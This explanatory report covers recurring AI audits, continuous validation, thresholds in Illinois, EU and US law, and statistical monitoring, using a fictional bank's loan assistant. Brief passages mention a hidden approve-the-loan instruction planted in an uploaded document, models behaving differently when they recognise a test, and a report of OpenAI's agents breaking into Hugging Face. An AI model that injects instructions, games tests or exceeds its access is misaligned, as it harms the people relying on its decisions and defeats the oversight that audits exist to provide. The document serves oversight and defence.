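# Regular independent audits and continuous testing of large AI systems, and the power to order changes

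## What a recurring AI audit is, and who takes part

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation responsible for it, against criteria stated in advance. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion. In a recurring regime, auditors return at intervals and after important changes to the system, testing continues between visits, and a public authority can order changes when the system falls short. Financial auditors and aviation inspectors have worked in similar ways for decades, but the idea of auditing algorithms is recent. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues.

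### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of areas such as quality management, but the same terms can be used for AI audits. Criteria are requirements from sources such as a law, a contract, an industry standard or an organisation's own policies. Evidence is anything relevant that the auditor can verify, such as records, measurements and test results. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to produce findings, then considers all the findings together to reach a conclusion. An auditor may therefore record several small failures and still conclude that a system is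 acceptable, or conclude that it is unacceptable because of one serious failure.

Auditors have limited time and money, so they usually work from samples. According to ISO, how much confidence a conclusion deserves depends on how well the auditor chose the sample.

Auditors vary in how independent they are of the company they audit. A company's own audit department does first-party audits, a customer checking its supplier does second-party audits, and an outside certifier or regulator does third-party audits. Mökander and colleagues point out that insiders can see everything but may collude with colleagues or find their advice ignored, while outsiders are more objective but often cannot get the information they need. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders also tend to distrust internal audits, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

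Researchers disagree about how much the word "audit" should cover. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) follow business accounting in separating "audit" from "assurance". They use "audit" for a check of a system's results, usually done after release and focused on what went wrong, and "assurance" for a broader review that also covers how people built and managed the system. Mökander and colleagues call both auditing. The broader sense suits a recurring regime better, because its auditors need to know how an organisation handles changes to its system as well as how the system has performed.

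### A bank, a model and the people around them

A fictional bank, with invented figures, serves as an example throughout. It decides 10,000 loan applications a month with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant consists of a large general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task and that others build products on), a set of written instructions, a connection to the applicants' files, and a screen where loan officers read its recommendations.

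The company that trained the model and supplies it is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. An applicant is an affected person, and may never see the assistant or know it exists. The auditor examines the system, and the authority is the public body with legal power to demand information and order changes. ISO adds another role, the audit client, which is whoever requests the audit. The client may be the bank, a regulator or a business partner.

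The bank answers to its applicants but cannot retrain the model, and the developer, who can, does not see the loan files. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes this as a general problem for companies that build on other firms' models, since they may bear responsibility for failures in technology over which they have little control. The EU's AI Act does not make clear how far such a company can modify a system before taking on further legal duties.

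### Evaluation, red-teaming, certification and impact assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. If the bank's engineers run old applications through the assistant and count the mistakes, they have evaluated it. Their count can become evidence in an audit once an independent person has checked the method, compared the result with a criterion and reported the conclusion.

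Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red team might give the loan assistant forged payslips, or hide an instruction to approve the loan inside an uploaded document. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens among ordinary applicants. Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to keep loosely structured red-teaming alongside standardised tests, because it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a test plan.

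Certification ends in a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It requires an existing standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. An audit can supply the grounds for a certificate, but it can also end in a critical report and no certificate. Verma and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, independent organisations known as notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems before they go on the market.

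An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system could harm and how. Kim and colleagues class it among the tools that organisations use mainly on themselves. An auditor can check whether the bank made its forecast competently, and later whether the forecast was correct.

Official usage is looser. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats audits, impact assessments and pre-release certifications as types of evaluation. It says audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limits and about the controls that govern it. Respondents to the agency's public consultation disagreed on whether independent audits were possible before experts had settled the criteria, and some feared "audit-washing", in which a company passes a weak audit and advertises the result. The objection about unsettled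 criteria has less force when a criterion is a number, such as a limit on wrong loan decisions, than when it is a contested idea such as fairness.

### The organisation, the model and the application

An auditor of a bank's AI loan assistant could examine the company that developed the underlying model, the model itself, or the assistant as the bank uses it. Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that auditors should examine all three and connect the results. At the time, the AI Act was still a proposal, and most technical audits assumed that a system had one function in a known setting. General-purpose models do not fit that assumption because their developers cannot foresee everything customers will do with them.

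In this scheme, governance audits examine the developer's organisation. Auditors review its risk and quality management, document how it built the model, and map who is responsible for which failures.

Model audits take place after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular job. Because the model has no single use to test against, auditors can inspect properties that do not depend on use, such as the completeness of the training data, or test the model on many plausible uses and combine the scores. Mökander and colleagues suggested assessing performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, but acknowledged that the measures are rough. For example, the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA gives a model a percentage score on 817 questions from 38 subject areas, but a high score does not establish that the model will be truthful in a specialised field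 such as lending.

Application audits examine the finished product. Auditors check whether its purpose is lawful and fits the developer's intended uses, and they assess how its outputs affect people, both before and after launch. Discrimination is mostly a matter for this kind of audit. A model audit can expose biased training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination varies with the context and the jurisdiction, so auditors must examine a bank's actual decisions to determine whether it treats applicants unlawfully.

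Each layer of auditing provides information that the others use. The report on the model lists its known weaknesses, and the application auditor checks whether the bank allowed for them. The bank sends its logs to the developer, which should use them to correct the model and its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a working process for making these corrections.

Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors should examine both applications and the technology beneath them, because some faults begin upstream, where only the developer can deal with them. Critics might still want auditors to concentrate on applications, since that is where harm happens. Brundage and colleagues go further than Mökander, arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose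 models of its time) or system. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole.

Neither proposal gives much attention to the bank's own management. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other firms' systems, and Mökander and colleagues thought governance audits of downstream firms impractical because there are so many of them. Yet a loan assistant can go wrong because nobody at the bank reads the error reports. The framework of Kim and colleagues does cover management, with interview questions for an organisation's leaders as well as its deployers, the end-users and the affected communities. The team has tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. These two trials and six interviews with experts are early evidence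 that the method is usable, and the team asks for larger and longer studies.

### Once round the cycle

Under the bank's criterion, no more than 10% of its loan decisions may be wrong. A decision is wrong if correctly applying the bank's lending rules to the applicant's file would have produced the opposite answer.

The auditors then get access to the files, the assistant's logs, a record of which version of the model was running, and the staff. The assurance level, a grade for how much confidence their conclusions deserve, depends on how much they can see and how much they have to take on trust. To test the decisions, credit specialists with no ties to the bank decide a sample of the applications again, without seeing the original outcomes. They find that 8% of the original decisions in the sample were wrong.

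The auditors report that the assistant meets the criterion, and they name the version and months their conclusion covers. An overall error rate of 8% still means about 800 wrong decisions a month if there are 10,000 applications, and the rate could be much higher for some groups, such as self-employed applicants.

Suppose the developer later updates the model and the error rate rises above the ceiling. The authority issues a corrective order, a binding instruction to change, restrict, suspend or withdraw a system. The bank might rewrite the assistant's instructions or send doubtful cases to a loan officer, or the developer might have to repair the model. The auditors then re-audit the system with a fresh sample of decisions to check that the fault is gone and that the repair has not caused a new one, such as repeatedly refusing applicants who could easily repay.

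### Why a single audit goes out of date

The 8% describes the assistant at the time of the audit. Brundage and colleagues write that audit conclusions about AI can become misleading "within days or weeks" because developers adjust the model, engineers alter the software around it, and users change their behaviour. In one quarter at the bank, the developer could retune the model to make it more cautious, and a bank engineer could connect a new source of credit data. Loan officers who used to check every recommendation could start accepting them without checking, and applicants could learn which phrases help. This gradual change in a system's inputs, behaviour or results is called drift, and it can make an earlier conclusion false even though nobody decided to change anything important.

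A supplier's decision can also take effect overnight. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this weakness. Davis and colleagues also cite a graver example, the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review and had not trained pilots to counter its errors.

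Mökander and colleagues noted in 2023 that most AI audits examined a system at a single point in time, and argued that effective audits would need some continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues now propose that every conclusion should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. This is difficult to apply because AI auditors have not yet agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should reopen a conclusion, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for what is material.

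### What researchers have called an audit

The loan assistant is a chain of parts from different suppliers, so the most relevant research concerns audits of whole systems. Davis and colleagues reviewed that research in 2026, screening 4,259 documents and keeping 58 that proposed, conducted or discussed an AI audit and considered how components, systems and surroundings fit together, not just the model. They compared these with practice in aerospace, where an audit needs an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a recognised standard, and tests at the level where the faults occur. The documents could be expected to largely meet the third requirement because of how they were selected, but they did badly on the first two.

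Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and more than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents offered more than 28 approaches and assessed 33 qualities, which makes their results hard to compare. About two thirds (65.5%) put forward a concept or proposal rather than applying an existing method. Only about three of the 58 documents (5.2%) concerned finance. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

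The review is better evidence about research than about current practice. Its database searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic sources, so they may have missed work by companies and community groups. Still, the search method probably doesn't explain the shortage of outside auditors. Davis and colleagues link the shortage to access, since insiders hold the data, the model's parameters and the authority to fix faults. Only about a quarter of the documents described any direct role for outside vendors. Documents that covered general-purpose models tended to treat the developer's and deployer's risks separately, and developers and deployers rarely worked together to trace a fault through the whole chain from development to deployment.

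## Which systems must be audited, and how often

A law that requires recurring audits has to define which companies or systems it covers. Legislators can base the definition on a company's revenue, the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or what people use it for. Nobody can measure the risk of harm directly, so each criterion is a substitute for it, and each leaves out some systems that could do serious damage.

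### Where laws draw the line

Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of an audit. But a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it has sold anything.

Legislators usually decide which models a law covers by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers know roughly what this number will be before training starts, so the law can apply from the first day. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while Illinois sets its threshold at 10^26. Fixed thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. A new model can match an older one with much less computation, particularly if its developer trains it on the older model's answers, and may then fall below the threshold. Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses while it works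 on a problem, which can improve its results considerably.

A capability threshold is more directly tied to risk. A law could, for example, cover any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Someone then has to test each model to find out whether the law applies, usually the developer, who has an interest in the result. Tests can also miss abilities that users discover months later. The AI Act uses capability to supplement its computing threshold, so the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below that threshold.

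A threshold based on use can cover small systems. The AI Act lists areas such as hiring, education and credit, so it covers even a simple program that scores loan applicants. Such a threshold works less well for uses that nobody declares. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's file into an ordinary chatbot and asks for advice, neither the chatbot's developer nor the authority is likely to find out.

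### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first American state to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning. Because a company must meet both conditions, the Act does not require audits of a high-revenue company that trains its models efficiently enough to stay under the computing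 threshold, or of a low-revenue company, however large its model.

The fictional bank may well earn more than $500 million, but it has not trained a frontier model, so the Act does not require an audit of its loan assistant. Auditing the model's developer would not help the bank's applicants much either, because the Act is about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. Wrongly refusing hundreds of loans a month falls well outside that definition.

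Companies must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. For a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, the duty would begin around the end of March 2029. The auditors check compliance with the section of the Act that requires developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and manage the risks of using their models internally. The same section requires a public report with each new frontier model and summaries of internal risks for the state's emergency management agency, by default every three months. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

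The auditors report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The Act does not require auditors to test models themselves. It also sets no minimum safety thresholds. Each developer defines its own, so a developer could choose lax thresholds, follow them and pass. The required audit does not directly cover the Act's rule that developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, because that rule is in a different section.

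Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy with a summary, and send copies to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the complete version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so an accident investigator could find out what the auditors had told the company beforehand. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, a modest sum for a company with revenues above $500 million.

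The Act sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need.

### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate much the same companies as the Illinois law but require no audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions and thresholds, which Illinois extended. MultiState reports that advocates also wanted independent audits in the two earlier laws, but the proposals failed. Both laws require a developer to publish its safety framework, but no outsider has to confirm that the developer follows it. California and New York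 may still benefit from the Illinois audits, because the companies will have to post the reports on their websites.

A federal law could replace this patchwork. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it too would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and would require them to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit their compliance with the transparency rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would certify these organisations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year and that the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress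 passed such a suspension before 2028, it could stop the Illinois audits before they started.

In July the sponsors introduced part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would impose independent audits and other duties in tiers based on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. However, President Trump opposed federal legislation, and Congress had reached an impasse by the end of September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

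The administration chose a voluntary accord instead. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

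In December the companies agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls. Some auditors may therefore start work before their audit criteria are complete, and the companies themselves will write those criteria. The accord also has the simplest threshold of all, since it applies only to companies that chose to sign, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

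### Europe's check before sale

The EU's AI Act does cover the loan assistant, because it classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. If the bank assembles the assistant itself and puts it into use under its own name, it may count as the assistant's provider, even though another company supplied the model.

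For credit, the provider does this assessment itself, examining its own quality management system and technical documentation and then declaring that the system complies. The same goes for the Act's other listed uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement, except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they must go to an outside notified body. AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's existing approval process. The Act therefore gives the bank's applicants some protection, but it does not guarantee them an independent audit as ISO defines it.

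A notified body that assesses a system under the Act's own procedure must then audit the provider's quality management system periodically, though the Act does not fix the interval. It may also run further tests on the AI system. Its certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, and the provider must pass a reassessment to renew them.

European legislators postponed these rules in 2026, largely because the technical standards were late. Requirements for the listed high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank that launches its assistant before then and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the assessment for years.

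Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had separate duties since August 2025. They must evaluate and red-team their models, but the Act itself does not require them to commission a recurring independent audit.

### Dates, events and expiry

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed three ways to decide when auditors should return. One is to require an audit every year, as Illinois, the EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's law on automated hiring tools do. A yearly schedule lets auditors plan their staffing, and a company cannot avoid the audit by claiming that nothing important has changed. But auditors may arrive when there is little new to examine, and a company may replace its main model between audits.

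Another approach ties the audit to events such as a new release, a serious incident or a substantial modification. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider changes a high-risk system in a way the original assessment did not plan for, if the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A bank that extended its loan assistant to screening job applicants would have changed the assistant's purpose. It is harder to say whether a new model version that answers more cautiously is a substantial modification, and the provider has to decide first. A company that wants to avoid a new assessment also has a reason to split a large change into many small ones. A system can also drift without any of these events, and that drift would not trigger an audit.

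In Illinois, certain events require developers to disclose information, but they don't trigger an early audit. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Brundage and colleagues propose a third approach, in which an audit's findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The bank's auditors could write that the 8% error rate they found holds only while the assistant runs on the same model version, self-employed people make up less than a fifth of applicants, and loan officers review every refusal. If the share of self-employed applicants rose to 30%, the finding would lapse even if the software hadn't changed. The auditors might need to redo only part of their work,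 such as checking a new sample of self-employed applicants.

Letting an audit's findings expire when its conditions no longer hold fits the technology better than a fixed date, but the rules are difficult to write. If any change to the model cancels the findings, a system with weekly updates will almost never have a valid audit. The findings will stay in force after they stop being accurate if only dramatic changes count. Companies will press for loose conditions, and someone has to keep checking whether the conditions still hold. A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop in case those checks fail.

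### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and a significant change normally needs a new review. This works better for hip implants than for software that improves as its maker retrains it on new data. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

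Under the guidance, the manufacturer should first describe the specific changes it intends to make. It should then set out a protocol for each change, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update. Finally, it should assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan, and the device must keep its intended use.

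For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it for scanners from two more manufacturers, and promise to release the new version only if it detects at least as many strokes as before without raising more false alarms. If the retrained program fails that test, the old version stays in use. The AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

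The bank could adopt such a plan for its own changes. Its auditors might agree in advance that engineers can reword the assistant's instructions if the new version gets no more than 10% of decisions wrong on a fresh sample, both overall and among self-employed applicants. The plan would be much less useful for changes to the underlying model, because the bank cannot describe in advance what the developer will change, and a new general-purpose model may behave differently in thousands of ways that no one listed. Even planned changes can add up, so the auditors should compare the latest version with both the previous version and the one they originally approved.

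### Is a year too long?

The speed of AI progress gives a rough test of whether annual audits are frequent enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that it completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of the best models grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If the best models could do 27-hour tasks at the time of one audit, the best models a year later could do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

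In practice the evidence would be even older. Suppose the auditors need three months after their last test to write the report, and the developer then takes the 30 days that Illinois allows for publication. The tests would be four months old when the report is published and about sixteen months old when the next report replaces it.

| Age of the auditors' tests | Growth in time horizon since then | Growth if the doubling time is 10% shorter or longer |
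|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 8 to 13 times |
| 16 months | 22 times | 16 to 31 times |

The 10% margin comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026). METR has to estimate how long people need for each task, sometimes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the calculations, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would matter for a law that required an audit once a model reached, say, a 40-hour horizon, but less for deciding how often auditors should return. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR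 timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a yearly audit of how AI performs in ordinary office work would go out of date less quickly than the table suggests. The benchmark trend is still relevant to the dangers that concern Illinois. A cyberattack is more like a benchmark task than most office work, because the attacker can tell whether an attempt succeeded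 and try again.

Neither trend measures risk. A tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times as many accidents, or ten times as many mistakes by the bank's assistant. The trend also compares new models with old ones, so a bank that keeps the same model version does not automatically gain the new abilities.

The best argument for a yearly audit is that organisations change more slowly than models. The Illinois auditors examine who is responsible for safety, whether those people have real authority, and whether the company follows its own procedures. They need a record to judge by, and a year normally produces four quarterly risk summaries, while two months might produce none. Other arguments are that developers have to review their frameworks only once a year and that experienced auditors are scarce.

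Management failures can also last long enough for a yearly audit to find them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months earlier, and that these concerns went unheeded. Auditors who interviewed staff and read internal messages during those months might have discovered the problem without running any tests.

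A control that stays the same can become inadequate when the model changes. For example, having staff review an agent's work at the end of each day could be enough while agents can work alone for only a few hours. It may not be enough for an agent that can carry out a plan lasting weeks, even if every reviewer follows the procedure perfectly. An auditor who checks only compliance would give the developer the same good report in both cases.

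A yearly audit of the organisation therefore makes sense, but major releases also need an independent check. Illinois comes close by requiring a large developer to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model. But the developer writes that summary itself, and no outsider has to check it until the next annual audit, by which time the company may have released another model. The six-monthly audits that Tech Times describes in the federal draft would shorten the wait, but at METR's rate, time horizons would still roughly triple between audits.

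## Testing a system continuously between audits

Continuous validation means repeatedly checking that a system in use still meets the criteria auditors applied to it. At the fictional bank, the main criterion is that no more than 10% of loan decisions are wrong.

Brundage and colleagues would leave matters that change slowly, such as governance, to periodic audits. They want software to monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as configuration and user behaviour, and raise an alert when the system moves outside the limits the auditors approved.

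### What the bank can watch

Configuration is the easiest thing to monitor. The bank can log the assistant's model version, written instructions and data sources, and use software to compare them every hour with the audited version. A new version number is a reason for staff to rerun their tests, even though the assistant may not have got worse. The log will not show changes that the developer makes without renaming the model.

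The bank can also track inputs and outputs across all 10,000 monthly applications. Inputs include the share of applicants who are self-employed and the kinds of documents they upload. Outputs include the approval rate and how often loan officers overrule the assistant. With so many decisions, even a rise in approvals from 60% to 62% would be too large to put down to chance, but it might only mean that better-off people had applied. A fall in overruling could mean either that the assistant has improved or that the officers have stopped reading the files.

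Outcomes matter more to the bank, but they arrive late. A borrower may take a year or more to default, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, but this would cost money and leave some people with debts they cannot afford.

Complaints come sooner, but mostly from applicants who were refused loans, since people seldom complain about a loan they should not have received. Applicants who do not know about the assistant cannot report it. Incident reports cover rare failures that a random sample would probably miss, such as a forged payslip that neither the assistant nor the loan officer detected.

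None of these signals measures the error rate. To do that, someone has to compare the decisions with correct answers.

### Fixed tests and live samples

One way to test the assistant between audits is to keep a set of old credit applications, with answers that specialists have agreed on, and rerun the assistant on them after every change. Because the applications stay the same, engineers can see which decisions have changed. They should run each application several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Once the specialists have agreed on the answers, the test takes little enough effort to run every night.

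A fixed test cannot detect a change in the applicants, and it usually leaves out the loan officers. It also becomes easier to pass over time, because engineers who see which cases fail will adjust the instructions until those cases succeed, even without meaning to cheat, and because the test files may end up in a later model's training data. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

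The usual way to prevent a system from learning the test is to keep the test secret and change it often. Auditors could replace a third of the test files each quarter and compare scores on the old and new files. A much better score on the old ones would suggest that the system had learned the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in test environments where the company cannot observe or influence what they do, and they point to similar arrangements in food safety, medical devices and car emissions. Secrecy is harder to keep when the test files pass through the developer's own servers, but auditors can make them less recognisable by mixing them with ordinary traffic.

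The other way is to re-examine a random sample of live decisions. Specialists decide each sampled application again without seeing the original result, as they did in the audit. If an outsider draws the sample after the decisions are final, neither the bank nor the developer can prepare for it. The sample reflects the current applicants, model and loan officers' habits. Specialists can judge whether the bank applied its lending rules correctly without waiting for borrowers to default, but they cannot judge whether those rules identify people who will repay.

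The bank should use both a live sample and a fixed test, because a live sample alone does not show why errors have increased. If the live error rate rises while the fixed test score stays level, the cause is probably a change in the applicants or the loan officers. If both get worse, engineers should look first at the model and its instructions.

Re-examination exposes payslips and bank statements to more people. To limit this, the specialists could work on the bank's own computers, with names removed from the files, and take away only the counts. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure enclaves, hardware that isolates data while a computer works on it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, which keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models outside normal production.

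The specialists' time also costs money. If each file takes half an hour to check, 500 files a month take 250 hours, or the work of one or two full-time specialists. A second AI model could check the files more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, so specialists would still have to check a sample of its answers.

### A monthly test of 500 decisions

Suppose the specialists re-examine 500 decisions a month. If the true error rate is still 8%, they will find 40 errors a month on average. The standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), or about 1.21 percentage points. A one-sided 5% test sets the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline, at 8% + 1.645 × 1.21% ≈ 10%. If the system has not worsened, its measured rate will still exceed that threshold by chance in about one month in twenty.

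If the true rate rises to 12%, the measured rate will vary around 12% with a standard deviation of about 1.45 percentage points. The alarm line is then about 1.4 standard deviations below that average, so the test detects the rise in about 92% of months.

But a sound system has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in twelve months, because its chance of getting through without one is 0.95^12, or about 54%. (An exact calculation sets the alarm at 51 errors and changes the 92% to 91% and the 46% to 43%.) After each false alarm, engineers look for a fault that does not exist, and after a few of them staff may start to ignore the monitor.

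The baseline is also uncertain. If the auditors had estimated the 8% from 500 files, the true rate could plausibly have been from 5.6% to 10.4%. If it had been 9% all along, the monthly test would raise a false alarm in about 22% of months.

The alarm line happens to equal the bank's 10% ceiling, but crossing it is only evidence that the error rate has risen above 8%, not proof that the bank has broken its criterion. To show with the same confidence that the true rate exceeds 10%, the specialists would have to find errors in about 12.2% of the sample. A test with that alarm line would miss a true rate of 12% in more than half of all months. The 10% line is therefore better as a trigger for investigation than as grounds for a penalty.

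### Testing by betting

The bank could reduce false alarms by making each monthly test stricter. If it divided the 5% risk of a false alarm among the twelve tests, the total for the year would stay within 5%, but each test would catch a rise to 12% only about two thirds of the time. Staff would also have to wait until the end of each month to look at the results, because checking early and stopping when the results looked bad would create more chances for a false alarm.

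Sequential tests allow people to check the results after every decision. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) developed such a test for AI systems in use. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is faulty. She bets on each result before she sees it, staking all her money each time on terms that can never put her in debt. If the system is sound, the bets are fair and she should not expect to gain, but if it is faulty, the odds favour her and her money tends to grow.

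For the bank, she starts with $1, and each re-examined decision multiplies her money by

1 + λ(x − 0.08)

where x is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, and λ sets how boldly she bets. The best λ for detecting a rise to 12% is about 0.54. A wrong decision then multiplies her money by 1.5, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.9565. The alarm goes off if she reaches $20.

Her gain from one wrong decision offsets her losses from about nine correct ones. At an error rate of 8%, there are 11.5 correct decisions for each wrong one, so her money tends to shrink. At 12% there are only about 7.3, so it tends to grow.

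The risk of a false alarm stays within 5% however long a sceptic keeps betting. If the system's error rate is exactly 8%, each bet multiplies her money by an average of 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.9565 = 1, so she neither gains nor loses on average. Suppose 1,000 sceptics each start with $1, bet against equally sound systems, and stop if they reach $20. Because the bets are fair, their expected total stays at $1,000. If more than 50 were expected to reach $20, the expected total would exceed $1,000, since the others can't have less than zero. So at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%, can be expected to trigger a false alarm. This result is called Ville's inequality. The limit also holds if the error rate is below 8%, because the bets then lose money on average.

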